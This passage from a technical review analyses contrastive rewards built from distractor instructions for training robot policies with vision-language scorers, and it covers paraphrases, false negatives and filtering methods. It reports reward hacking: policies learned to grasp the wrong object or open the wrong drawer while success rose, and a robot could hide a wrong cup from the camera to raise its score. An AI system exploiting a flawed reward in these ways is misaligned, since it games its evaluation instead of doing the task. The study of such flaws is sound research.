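In the second row, the similar distractor cuts the reward for the wrong cup to 0.36, which is still above the average reward. The wrong cup becomes less common only later, when enough attempts succeed to raise the average above 0.36. A designer who stops training early or watches only the success rate could miss this.

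The unrelated distractors delay the penalty for the wrong cup because they give the robot credit for doing something with a cup. That credit is useful while the robot is learning to grasp but harmful once it can. Using only the blue-cup instruction as a distractor avoids the delay but gives no credit for grasping itself. The margin keeps all four distractors but counts only the strongest, so it still penalises the wrong cup from the start. It seems the better choice here, as long as the strongest distractor is really wrong.

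Luo and colleagues tested the rule in nine studies, and it correctly predicted in all nine whether wrong-object behaviour would grow. They made seven of these predictions before training. In one task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The rule predicted that wrong-object behaviour would grow in only one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, such attempts disappeared.

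The effect also appeared on a physical robot, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer and failed in 8.3% of trials. This rate rose to 24.2% after training in simulation on Robometer's score, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's own measure of how far the right drawer had opened. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer's score and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure, so both rewards would have seemed to work if judged by success rate alone.

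Under stronger optimisation, the success rate can fall sharply. In a simpler version of the drawer task, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that shape the robot's movement. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

All of these policies trained on the score of a single instruction, so they support the rule about averages but not any choice of distractors. Luo and colleagues contrasted two instructions only when they rescored stored attempts, and a policy trained on the difference between the two scores would have received more reward for the wrong drawer.

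The paper's fix changes the trajectory instead of the instruction. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the top drawer, which the instruction doesn't name, then looks like an attempt that did nothing. On the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained.

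This provides the contrast a distractor is meant to provide, without requiring the scorer to identify which drawer is "middle". But it would also stand a knocked-over glass back up before scoring, so the accident would again go unpenalised. The opposite rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

### Errors that current scorers miss

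The knocked-over glass did not lower the reward because the scorer's deduction cancelled, but an accident can also go unpenalised when the scorer makes no deduction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) give an example in *Position*. A robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high rewards. The instruction explicitly mentioned the bowl, so a distractor that mentions it would probably not have helped.

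They also compared the models with people's judgements of real robot attempts. For picking and placing objects, the models' choice of the better of two attempts matched people's in 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or middle sixties for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where chance is 50%. In a video of a robot pouring nuts onto a plate, two of the models kept raising the reward even though some nuts landed beside the plate. The models scored attempts under one instruction, so these results don't directly show how distractors affect scoring. But what a distractor can do is still limited, because $q$ can only use differences that the scorer detects.

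Tian and colleagues argue that the remedy is more recordings of failed, clumsy and unsafe behaviour. Showing one of the models a few real failure videos as examples brought its judgements closer to people's.

The benchmark in the survey by Liang and colleagues is larger and separates kinds of error. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, and the survey tests 27 scorers on it. One test uses 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or did something the instruction ruled out, such as using the wrong destination. These failures scored at least as well as a typical completed attempt at the same task 3% of the time with Flora-Rewarder, 9% with Robometer, 50% with VLAC-Cut and 72% with VLAC-8B. All four models were built to judge robots. With 34 attempts, each error adds about 3 points, so only the large differences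 mean much.

Identifying the moment of the error was harder. General-purpose vision-language models often lowered their score when the robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they did so barely more often than at other times. The specialised models responded to wrong placements more often, but none caught more than half of them. Unlike a drop, which is visibly a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress until someone checks the destination against the instruction.

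A contrastive score does make that check in principle, because it compares how well the video fits "put the book on the shelf" with how well it fits "put the book on the desk". Choosing between two descriptions may be easier than noticing that one is wrong. The survey didn't test this, because it scored each video only under its own instruction, and the drawer results suggest that the comparison can fail too.

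Scorers responded somewhat better when the robot achieved something and then lost it. Robometer and one version of the Robo-Dopamine model caught more than half of these losses. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked the shelf over. Five of nine models withdrew the credit they had given, while two others ended with a higher score than before the fall. Distractors help little with this kind of error, because few task sets include an instruction that describes both putting the books back and knocking the shelf over, and a deduction that applies under every instruction cancels out when the scores are compared.

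None of the 27 scorers could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge. A contrastive score offers a partial substitute. If an arm blocks the view of the cup, a good scorer should rate the red-cup and blue-cup instructions equally, and $q$ can't exceed one half. But a robot that has taken the wrong cup can then raise its score by keeping the cup out of view. Suppose both instructions score 3.75 when the cup is hidden. With the three unrelated distractors in the set, $q$ is then 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a red cup in plain sight and 0.36 for a blue one. A second camera would be a better defence against this than another distractor.

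### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments trained policies that differed only in their distractors. The ablation in *MineDojo* changed the reward formula, the one in *RoboReward* changed the scorer's training data, and Luo and colleagues trained no policy on the contrast between two drawers. The effects described here for the cups follow from the formula, but their size with a real scorer and learner is unknown.

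The stacking task used by Luo and colleagues would suit a direct test. When the decoy cube was blue instead of nearly red, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on where the cube had stood, so the score can reflect the difference that a distractor would describe. A designer could keep Robometer and the learning algorithm fixed and train one group of policies with unrelated distractors, a second with "place the blue cube on the block" and a third with both. Counting decoy stacks separately from other failures throughout training would show whether the similar distractor reduces them and whether the unrelated ones delay that reduction.

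## Paraphrases and other instructions that the trajectory also satisfies

A robot that puts the red cup on the shelf also satisfies "place the red cup on the shelf", "put a cup on the shelf" and "pick up a cup". If the distractor set contains any of these instructions, the robot loses reward for satisfying it, even though it can't follow the target instruction without doing so.

### What one paraphrase does to the score

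A paraphrase and the target agree about every trajectory. If the scorer also gives them the same score, a set with $m$ paraphrases repeats the target's term $m$ times in the denominator of $q$. Writing $q_0$ for the score without the paraphrases,

$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{1}{q_0} + m$$

Since $q_0$ is at most 1, $q$ cannot exceed $1/(m+1)$. Even for a perfect trajectory, $q$ is at most $1/2$ with one paraphrase and $1/5$ with four.

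In the cup example, "place the red cup on the shelf" scores 4.0 on trajectory A (red cup) and 3.5 on trajectory B (blue cup), the same scores as the target instruction. Adding it to the three unrelated distractors lowers $q$ from 0.937 to 0.484 for A and from 0.901 to 0.474 for B. A still has the higher $q$, because the formula always gives a higher $q$ to the trajectory with the higher $q_0$.

But the gap between them shrinks from 0.037 to 0.010. A robot now does better by taking the blue cup if it fails in more than 3.5% of its attempts at the red one, compared with 5.3% before. A yes-or-no reward with a threshold above one half is never given. The margin over the best distractor is zero for both cups, because the paraphrase is always the strongest distractor and ties with the target.

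Paraphrases also make scores less comparable between tasks. If the set holds four other wordings of "close the drawer" and none of "water the plant", a perfect trajectory earns at most 0.2 for the drawer and nearly 1 for the plant. Holtzman and colleagues describe the same effect, called surface form competition, over all possible sentences rather than a short list.

### When the scorer prefers one wording

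The order of trajectories stays the same only if the scorer treats both wordings alike. Suppose "place" usually described a slow, careful movement in the scorer's training videos. The paraphrase then scores half a point above the target if the robot lowers the cup gently, and half a point below if the robot drops it the last few centimetres.

| | Red cup, lowered gently | Red cup, dropped | Blue cup, dropped |
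|---|---|---|---|
| "put the red cup on the shelf" (target) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| "place the red cup on the shelf" | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| $q$ with the three unrelated distractors | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| $q$ with the paraphrase as well | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With the paraphrase in the distractor set, dropping the wrong cup scores higher than gently lowering the right one. The person who said "put" didn't ask for a rough landing, so this preference comes entirely from a bias in the scorer. *ROBORMBENCH* found robot reward models whose judgment of a fixed trajectory could reverse when the instruction was merely reworded.

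### Excluding a paraphrase or merging it with the target

A designer who finds a paraphrase can delete it from the set or merge it with the target. Merging adds the paraphrase's probability to the target's, so $q$ becomes the probability of the target's meaning instead of its exact wording. The table compares the two options for the cups and shows the effect of merging the blue-cup instruction by mistake. The last column gives the failure rate above which the wrong cup scores higher on average, under the same assumptions as before.

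| Treatment | $q$ for A | $q$ for B | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the paraphrase in | 0.484 | 0.474 | 3.5% |
| Exclude it | 0.937 | 0.901 | 5.3% |
| Add its probability to the target's | 0.968 | 0.948 | 3.5% |
| Average the two wordings' terms | 0.937 | 0.901 | 5.3% |
| Add the probability of "put the blue cup on the shelf" by mistake | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0% |

If the wordings score alike, adding their probabilities only multiplies $q$ by $m+1$. This makes thresholds work again and tasks comparable, but it scales every trajectory's reward by the same factor, so the robot has as much incentive to take the wrong cup as it had with the paraphrase left in. Averaging the wordings' terms $e^{s}$ instead of adding them avoids this and gives the same result as exclusion.

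Addition also gives the target an unfair advantage over close distractors, because the red-cup request has two entries and the blue-cup request only one. When the set contains the unrelated instructions, the blue-cup instruction and the paraphrase, a trajectory with the wrong cup gets a $q$ of 0.53, which passes a threshold of one half. A designer who merges paraphrases should therefore also group the distractors by meaning and average within each group.

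Exclusion needs only a list of paraphrases to delete, but the reward still depends on how the scorer responds to the target's wording. Merging can reduce that dependence. If five wordings each introduce an independent error of about the same size, averaging their scores cuts the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Averaging does not remove errors that the wordings share, such as those caused by a scorer's insensitivity to colour.

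As the last row of the table shows, merging the blue-cup instruction by mistake makes the two cups worth exactly the same. Mistakenly excluding it only returns the designer to the unrelated set, which still slightly favours the red cup. Merging therefore requires much stronger evidence that two instructions are equivalent.

### Evidence from training search models

The closest experimental comparison comes from text search. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to find false negatives in training data for search models, meaning passages labelled as wrong that did answer the question. They either dropped these passages or relabelled them as correct, then trained two models, the small E5 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, on each version of the data.

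The table gives nDCG@10 scores on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. The score measures how well a model ranks its top ten results, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and test | Data unchanged | False negatives dropped | False negatives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, all 16 datasets | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| E5, 7 datasets unlike the training data | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 datasets | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
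| Qwen2.5-7B, 7 datasets unlike the training data | 0.441 | 0.433 | 0.454 |

Relabelling scored highest in every row, while dropping improved E5 slightly and Qwen2.5-7B not at all. The gains varied across datasets, and on one fact-checking dataset relabelling lowered E5's score from 0.391 to 0.367. The quality of the judge also mattered more for relabelling. When a stronger language model rechecked the first model's findings, E5's score on the seven unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.437 to 0.445 with relabelling but stayed at about 0.43 with dropping. This fits the asymmetry in the cup example, although a single training run per condition can't establish it.

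These results apply better to training a scorer than to calculating a reward, because relabelling a passage adds a correct training example, while merging a paraphrase at scoring time does not train the scorer.

Zhao and colleagues used paraphrases as correct examples when training their scorer for navigation instructions. They translated the instructions into ten other languages and back, which expanded about 14,000 matching pairs to 110,601. To remove bad translations and near-copies, they kept only paraphrases within a middle range of BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. With the paraphrases, the area under the curve rose from 68.5% to 71.3% in the main test and from 68.3% to 72.2% on a second set of routes. Detection of swapped directions fell slightly, from 83.9% to 83.1%.

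A BLEU filter doesn't check meaning, so a translation that turned "left" into "right" could pass it. Liang and colleagues took a larger risk of this kind in their navigation experiments. Besides using synonyms and back-translation, they had a language model insert or replace words according to context, and assumed that the meaning stayed the same. But "right" fits most contexts where "left" does, and swapping them would produce a minimal edit labeled as a paraphrase, which is the mistake in the last row of the cup table.

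### Equivalence by fulfilment

Whether two instructions are paraphrases depends on the scene as well as the words. If the only cup in the room is red, "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the red cup on the shelf" require the same behaviour. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, give a definition that allows for this. They studied recordings of people using websites and Android phones, and asked whether a description of the user's goal matched the instruction the user had received.

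In their definition, task A *satisfies* task B in a given environment if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A also fulfils B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but the reverse doesn't hold. Two tasks *match* if each satisfies the other. "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10–12 people" on a website that classes tables of that size as large.

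Let $F(\ell)$ be the set of reasonable trajectories that fulfil instruction $\ell$ in the scene. The definition separates paraphrases from other kinds of overlap.

| Relation | Distractor for "put the red cup on the shelf" |
|---|---|
| Equivalent: $F(d) = F(\ell^*)$ | "place the red cup on the shelf" |
| More general: $F(\ell^*) \subset F(d)$ | "put a cup on the shelf" |
| More specific: $F(d) \subset F(\ell^*)$ | "put the red cup on the left end of the shelf" |
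| Partial overlap | "close the drawer" |
| Incompatible | "leave the red cup on the table" |

The definition refers to every reasonable trajectory because a single trajectory can satisfy two different instructions. In one recording, the person booked a truck that was both the cheapest available and the only one with 12-inch wheels. Two people who watched it described the goal as booking the cheapest truck, but the instruction was to book one with 12-inch wheels. With other prices, the two instructions would lead to different trucks.

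Distractors that the trajectory satisfies but that aren't equivalent to the original instruction may be much more common than true paraphrases. When GPT-4 described web recordings, the trajectory fulfilled 86% of its descriptions, but only 44% matched the original instruction, so at least 42% fit the trajectory without being equivalent to the instruction. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share was at least 29%. Both models date from 2024. They were also trying to describe the trajectory, so the share should be lower among distractors written to be wrong.

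### More general instructions

"Put a cup on the shelf" is a useful distractor even though it is true of trajectory A, because it is also true of trajectory B. Suppose it scores 4.0 on both. Adding it to the three unrelated distractors gives 0.484 for A and 0.363 for B. The gap grows from 0.037 to 0.121, and the robot would have to fail in 43% of its attempts at the red cup before the blue one gave a higher average reward. The general instruction removes most of the reward for shelving just any cup, as the neutral description "a cup on the shelf" did in an earlier example.

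A distractor that the trajectory also satisfies imposes the same ceiling of one half as a paraphrase, but a better scorer would raise it. *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) describes the size principle. If several hypotheses fit an example drawn at random from what the true hypothesis allows, the hypothesis that allows the fewest possibilities makes the example most probable.

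By this principle, a trajectory is better evidence for a narrow instruction than for a broad one. With five cups on the table, an agent that follows "put a cup on the shelf" and chooses at random takes the red cup one time in five, while an agent that follows the target always takes it. Trajectory A is five times as probable under the target, so the general instruction should score $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ points lower. With a score of 2.4 on both trajectories, the general instruction gives a $q$ of 0.79 for A and 0.69 for B.

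The advantage multiplies with independent examples, so three red cups in three separate attempts favour the narrower request by a factor of 125. Training a scorer only to judge whether an instruction was fulfilled does not teach it the size principle, because both instructions were fulfilled.

A general instruction that the wrong behaviours also satisfy should therefore usually stay in the set, with any threshold lowered to allow for the ceiling. But like "move the arm" in the previous section, it can mask the effect of more useful distractors.

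### More specific instructions

A distractor that is more specific than the target penalizes the robot for a choice that the person left open. Suppose the target is now "put a cup on the shelf" and the table holds a red, a blue and a green cup. The target scores 4.0 whichever cup the robot takes. A distractor that names a colour scores 4.0 if the robot takes that cup and 3.5 if it takes another.

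| Added to the three unrelated distractors | $q$, red cup | $q$, blue cup | $q$, green cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Put the red cup on the shelf" | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus "put the blue cup on the shelf" | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| The same, plus "put the green cup on the shelf" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The red-cup distractor teaches the robot to avoid the red cup. Adding the blue-cup distractor removes the preference for blue over red, but the robot still prefers the green cup, which no distractor names. Only a complete list of refinements treats the cups equally, and it lowers every reward to 0.30 without teaching the robot anything.

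Linguists call this cancellation the symmetry problem. Listeners who hear "she ate some of the cakes" usually infer that she didn't eat them all, because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all", and the same reasoning from that alternative leads to the conclusion that she ate every cake. If both alternatives count, the two inferences cancel and the listener can draw neither conclusion. Any theory of what listeners infer therefore has to explain why "all" counts and "some but not all" doesn't.

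Katzir (2007), in *Structurally-Defined Alternatives*, proposed that an alternative must be no more complex than the sentence. A listener can form alternatives by deleting parts of the sentence or replacing them with parts that are no more complex. Replacing "some" with "all" meets this condition, while "some but not all" adds material. Fox and Katzir (2011), in *On the Characterization of Alternatives*, extended the account to sentences with focus, such as those with "only". They argued that context alone cannot break the symmetry between the two alternatives, because a context that makes one relevant makes the other relevant too.

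Katzir's condition works quite well as a rule for distractors. For the target "put the red cup on the shelf", it allows "put the blue cup on the shelf" by replacement and "put the cup on the shelf" by deletion. It rules out "put the red cup on the left end of the shelf", which adds a requirement that the person never mentioned.

The rule misses instructions that are more specific than the target but use no more words. "Pick up an apple" is as simple as "pick up a fruit", but a robot told to pick up a fruit shouldn't lose reward for choosing an apple. Besides checking length, a designer therefore has to exclude any distractor whose completion also fulfils the target.

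The size principle makes these distractors worse. With five cups, an agent told to take the red one is five times as likely to produce a red-cup trajectory as an agent told to take any cup. If a robot is told to take any cup and happens to choose the red one, a scorer that applies the principle would give it a $q$ of at most one sixth, even though it obeyed. This is sound for inferring the instruction, but it is a bad reward when the user only wanted a cup.

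### Steps and other tasks completed on the way

"Pick up the red cup" is also more general than the target in the formal sense, because shelving a cup requires picking it up. Unlike "put a cup on the shelf", it is completely satisfied by a half-finished attempt. If the robot lifts the red cup and then stops, the target scores 1.5 and "pick up the red cup" scores 4.0.

| Distractors | $q$ for doing nothing | $q$ for lifting the red cup | $q$ for shelving it |
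|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| The same, plus "pick up the red cup" | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

When the distractor set includes lifting the cup, which is a step of the target task, lifting the cup earns less than doing nothing. A robot that has never completed the task would learn to leave the cup alone. A designer should therefore exclude steps of the target task from the distractors while the robot is still learning them. Later, the same distractor could help correct a robot that habitually stops halfway.

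A correct trajectory can also satisfy an unrelated instruction, either by accident or because the task requires it. "Close the drawer" scored 0 on trajectory A, in which the robot didn't touch the drawer. If the robot also closes the drawer and this score rises to 4.0, $q$ falls from 0.94 to 0.49. When an open drawer blocks the way to the shelf, every successful trajectory has to close it, so the designer should remove that distractor for this scene. When closing the drawer is optional, the distractor penalizes a side effect. Some people would want that penalty and others would be pleased that the drawer was closed, so the designer should choose deliberately whether to include it.

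A successful demonstration in the same scene settles many of these cases. If the demonstrator had to close the drawer to complete the task, the designer should remove the distractor about closing it. As with written distractors, the designer should make this check once before scoring begins, not for each attempt.

In some episodes, no set of distractors can reward the right behaviour, because nothing the agent does distinguishes the requested task from another. For example, the Android recordings of Berkovitch and colleagues included tasks such as "Turn WiFi on" on phones where the Wi-Fi was already on. Such a recording looks just like one for "Show WiFi settings".

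Two instructions can also overlap for only part of a trajectory. Kondoh and colleagues found that the value their system assigned to a robot's actions dipped slightly just after the robot grasped a bottle. They suggest that the goal was still ambiguous at that moment because the demonstrations included both putting the bottle on a rack and putting it in a cabinet. If a reward scores every step, these two instructions are equivalent for the first half of the task and incompatible afterwards. Excluding either would lose the contrast at the end, so it is better to keep both and score only the part of the trajectory where they differ.

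### Asking a model about both directions

A language model can test whether a distractor is equivalent to the target by answering two questions: would every reasonable trajectory that fulfils the target also fulfil the distractor, and would every reasonable trajectory that fulfils the distractor also fulfil the target? A yes to both indicates a paraphrase. A yes to only the first indicates that the distractor is more general than the target, and a yes to only the second indicates that it is more specific. If both answers are no, some trajectories may still fulfil both instructions, which the demonstration check can catch.

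Berkovitch and colleagues had GPT-4o list the requirements of both tasks, compare them one by one, look for a counterexample and then decide whether one task satisfies the other. One of their worked examples compares the cheapest flight to London with a flight to London for under $500. The cheapest flight costs $450 at the time of the recording, but prices can rise, so the first task doesn't satisfy the second.

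Three of the researchers agreed with one another on whether one task satisfied another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.48. Current models may well do better, but a designer who relies on one should first measure its agreement with people on a sample of instructions.

The definition also needs adapting to its purpose. The GPT-4o prompt treats "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable, which is harmless for judging a description of what someone did. But in a reward, it would count instructions as the same even when they differ in whether the agent spends the person's money.

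The guidelines for the human judges conflict with the formal definition on general instructions. Under the guidelines, reserving a particular model of truck usually doesn't satisfy "reserve a truck", because the two instructions could lead to different results at another time. It does satisfy the formal definition, since everyone who reserves that model has reserved a truck. A designer has to choose between these interpretations in advance, because the choice determines which distractors the test classifies as more general.

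### Why similarity cut-offs remove minimal edits

Dropping every distractor that is too similar to the target takes less work. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024), in *NV-Retriever*, compared ways of doing this for search. Skipping a fixed number of the top-ranked passages ignores their scores, so it may discard useful wrong passages and keep correct ones. A fixed maximum score ignores how well the known correct passage scores on the same question. They instead set the limit as a percentage of that passage's score, and 95% worked best. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* took its 95% limit from this work.

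Thakur and colleagues object that the method assumes false negatives always score above 95% of the correct passage's score, although this varies from case to case. The method has a more basic problem with instructions, because a minimal edit can be at least as close to the target in wording as a paraphrase is.

| Distractor for "put the red cup on the shelf" | Words in common | Should it stay? |
|---|---|---|
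| "**place** the red cup on the shelf" | 6 of 7 | No |
| "put the **blue** cup on the shelf" | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| "**stand** the **crimson mug** on the **ledge**" | 3 of 7 | No |

A limit on shared words can't remove the paraphrases and keep the edit, because any limit strict enough to remove the crimson mug also removes the blue cup. Text embeddings can have the same problem, so applying the filter from *RzenEmbed* to instructions might discard the most informative distractors first.

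A limit on the scorer's output is safer than a limit on wording, provided the scorer can distinguish the edited instruction from the target. *Learning video retrieval models with relevance-aware online mining* (2022) first uses a separate relevance measure to remove captions that describe the video well enough to count as correct. From the rest, it selects the caption that the model being trained scores highest. A high score from that model therefore can't disqualify a distractor, but the relevance measure has to be reliable.

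For edits, the designer knows which element changed and needs to check only that element. Zhao and colleagues did this when they swapped landmarks. They treated "stairs" and "staircase" as synonyms and never exchanged one for the other. Minimal edits don't need the similarity filter if a person or a language model confirms that the old and new words differ in meaning in this scene.

Stored trajectories can also be used to test whether an instruction is a paraphrase of the target. A paraphrase's score should differ from the target's by about the same amount on every trajectory. In the cup example, the target's score minus the paraphrase's is 0 on both A and B, while the target's score minus the blue-cup instruction's is 0.5 on A and −0.5 on B. The test uses the scorer to judge equivalence by fulfilment, so it works only if the stored trajectories include the relevant mistakes and the scorer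 can detect them.

### How common false negatives are

In search data, most of the closest candidates are often false negatives. Moreira and colleagues report that *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) found that about 70% of the passages most similar to a question in MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, should have counted as correct. For one query in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), 45 of the top 50 passages were relevant, although the training data usually marks only one passage per question as relevant.

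*RocketQA* dealt with this by having a slower, more accurate model read each question and passage together, then discarding the supposedly wrong passages that it rated highly. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* keeps such passages but trains a second model to give them less weight. Thakur and colleagues screened all the data with GPT-4o mini, then rechecked what it flagged with the more expensive GPT-4o. The table shows the share of questions with at least one false negative, calculated from their counts.

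| Dataset | Supposedly wrong passages per question | GPT-4o mini | After GPT-4o's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 25 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA | 15 | 66% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 98.5 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER | 20 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 20 | 13% | 6% |
| SCIDOCSRR | 20 | 16% | 3% |

For MS MARCO, the paper's text gives a maximum of 56%, but its counts are 326,301 out of 485,823, or 67%. Outside MS MARCO, GPT-4o rejected almost half of what the cheaper model had flagged. A designer who merged instructions based only on the cheaper model's flags would therefore often merge instructions that differ.

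Even a low rate of false negatives per item can affect a large share of sets. If false negatives occurred independently across the 25 passages, a rate of just over 4% per passage would be enough to affect 67% of the questions. These rates are for web documents, where many pages answer the same question. A list of household tasks may contain fewer paraphrases, or more if several people wrote instructions for the same recordings.

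### Correcting the sum without finding the paraphrases

*ARHN* (2026) relabels false negatives with openly available language models. It also describes methods that don't identify false negatives, some of which make the training objective less sensitive to errors in the negative set. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates how much false negatives contribute to the denominator and subtracts that amount.

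Let $\rho$ be the share of the pool that is equivalent to the target. The average of $e^{s}$ over the pool mixes equivalent instructions with truly different ones, so the average over the different ones is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{different}}\left[e^{s}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\left[e^{s}\right] - \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{equivalent}}\left[e^{s}\right]}{1 - \rho}$$

With the three unrelated distractors and one paraphrase, $\rho = 1/4$. On trajectory A, the four terms average 14.56. Subtracting a quarter of 54.60 and dividing by 3/4 gives 1.22, exactly the average of the three unrelated terms.

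The correction works this well only when the set contains exactly the expected share of paraphrases. If the designer still assumes $\rho = 1/4$ but the fourth instruction is another unrelated one with a score of 0, the estimate is −16.7, which is impossible for an average of positive numbers. Chuang and colleagues replace such values with the lowest one the scorer could produce. The errors tend to even out over large training batches, but not in a reward based on four distractors.

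A fixed set of distractors for one task is small enough for a person to read. If 4% of candidates are false negatives, a set of 31 has a 72% chance of containing at least one. A check that catches nine out of ten false negatives reduces that chance to 12%.
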